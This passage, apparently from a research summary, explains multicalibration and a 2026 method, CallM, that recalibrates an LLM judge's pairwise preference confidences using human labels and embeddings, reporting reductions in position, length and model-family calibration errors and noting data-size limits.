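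Multicalibration addresses this by requiring the average error to be close to zero in every group at every level of the predicted score. The groups can overlap. A typical program searches for a group and score range where the predictions are too high or too low, adjusts them, and repeats the search. Each substantial adjustment lowers the squared error, so the process eventually stops.

In October 2026, *A CallM Judge Is a Better Judge* (2026) applied this idea to pairwise choices. The judge, Meta's open model Muse-Glimmer-30B, reported its confidence that people would prefer the first of two answers. The method, CallM, adjusts this confidence using human preferences and embeddings of the two answers. It can correct errors in groups that nobody has named, as long as the pattern of errors can be recovered from the embeddings.

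The researchers tested CallM on five datasets and measured the largest calibration error among groups defined by position, length or model family. CallM reduced this error by a median of 64% for position, 60% for length and 46% for family. The best figures for the other methods in the main comparison were 36%, 22% and 31%. Most of those methods don't learn from human labels, which gives CallM an advantage, but it also did better than ordinary calibration methods that use labels. Its accuracy in predicting human preferences was on average 4.6 percentage points higher than the raw judge's.

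Telling the program which groups to check lowered the error for length by another 32% on average. It also reduced the errors for position and family in every dataset that allowed the comparison.

CallM needs many labels to work well. The largest dataset has 73,900 comparisons and the smallest has 709, and each test used four-fifths of a dataset's comparisons for fitting. Without named groups, the remaining error for position was 2.8% on the largest dataset and 13.4% on the smallest. Rare groups are also harder to correct because their errors are harder to measure.

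The experiments covered only choices between two answers, and the researchers leave ratings of single answers to future work. The requirement carries over easily to such ratings, since an average error can also be zero on a scale from 1 to 5. But it is an open question whether the method would improve on isotonic regression with the few hundred ratings in a typical anchor set.
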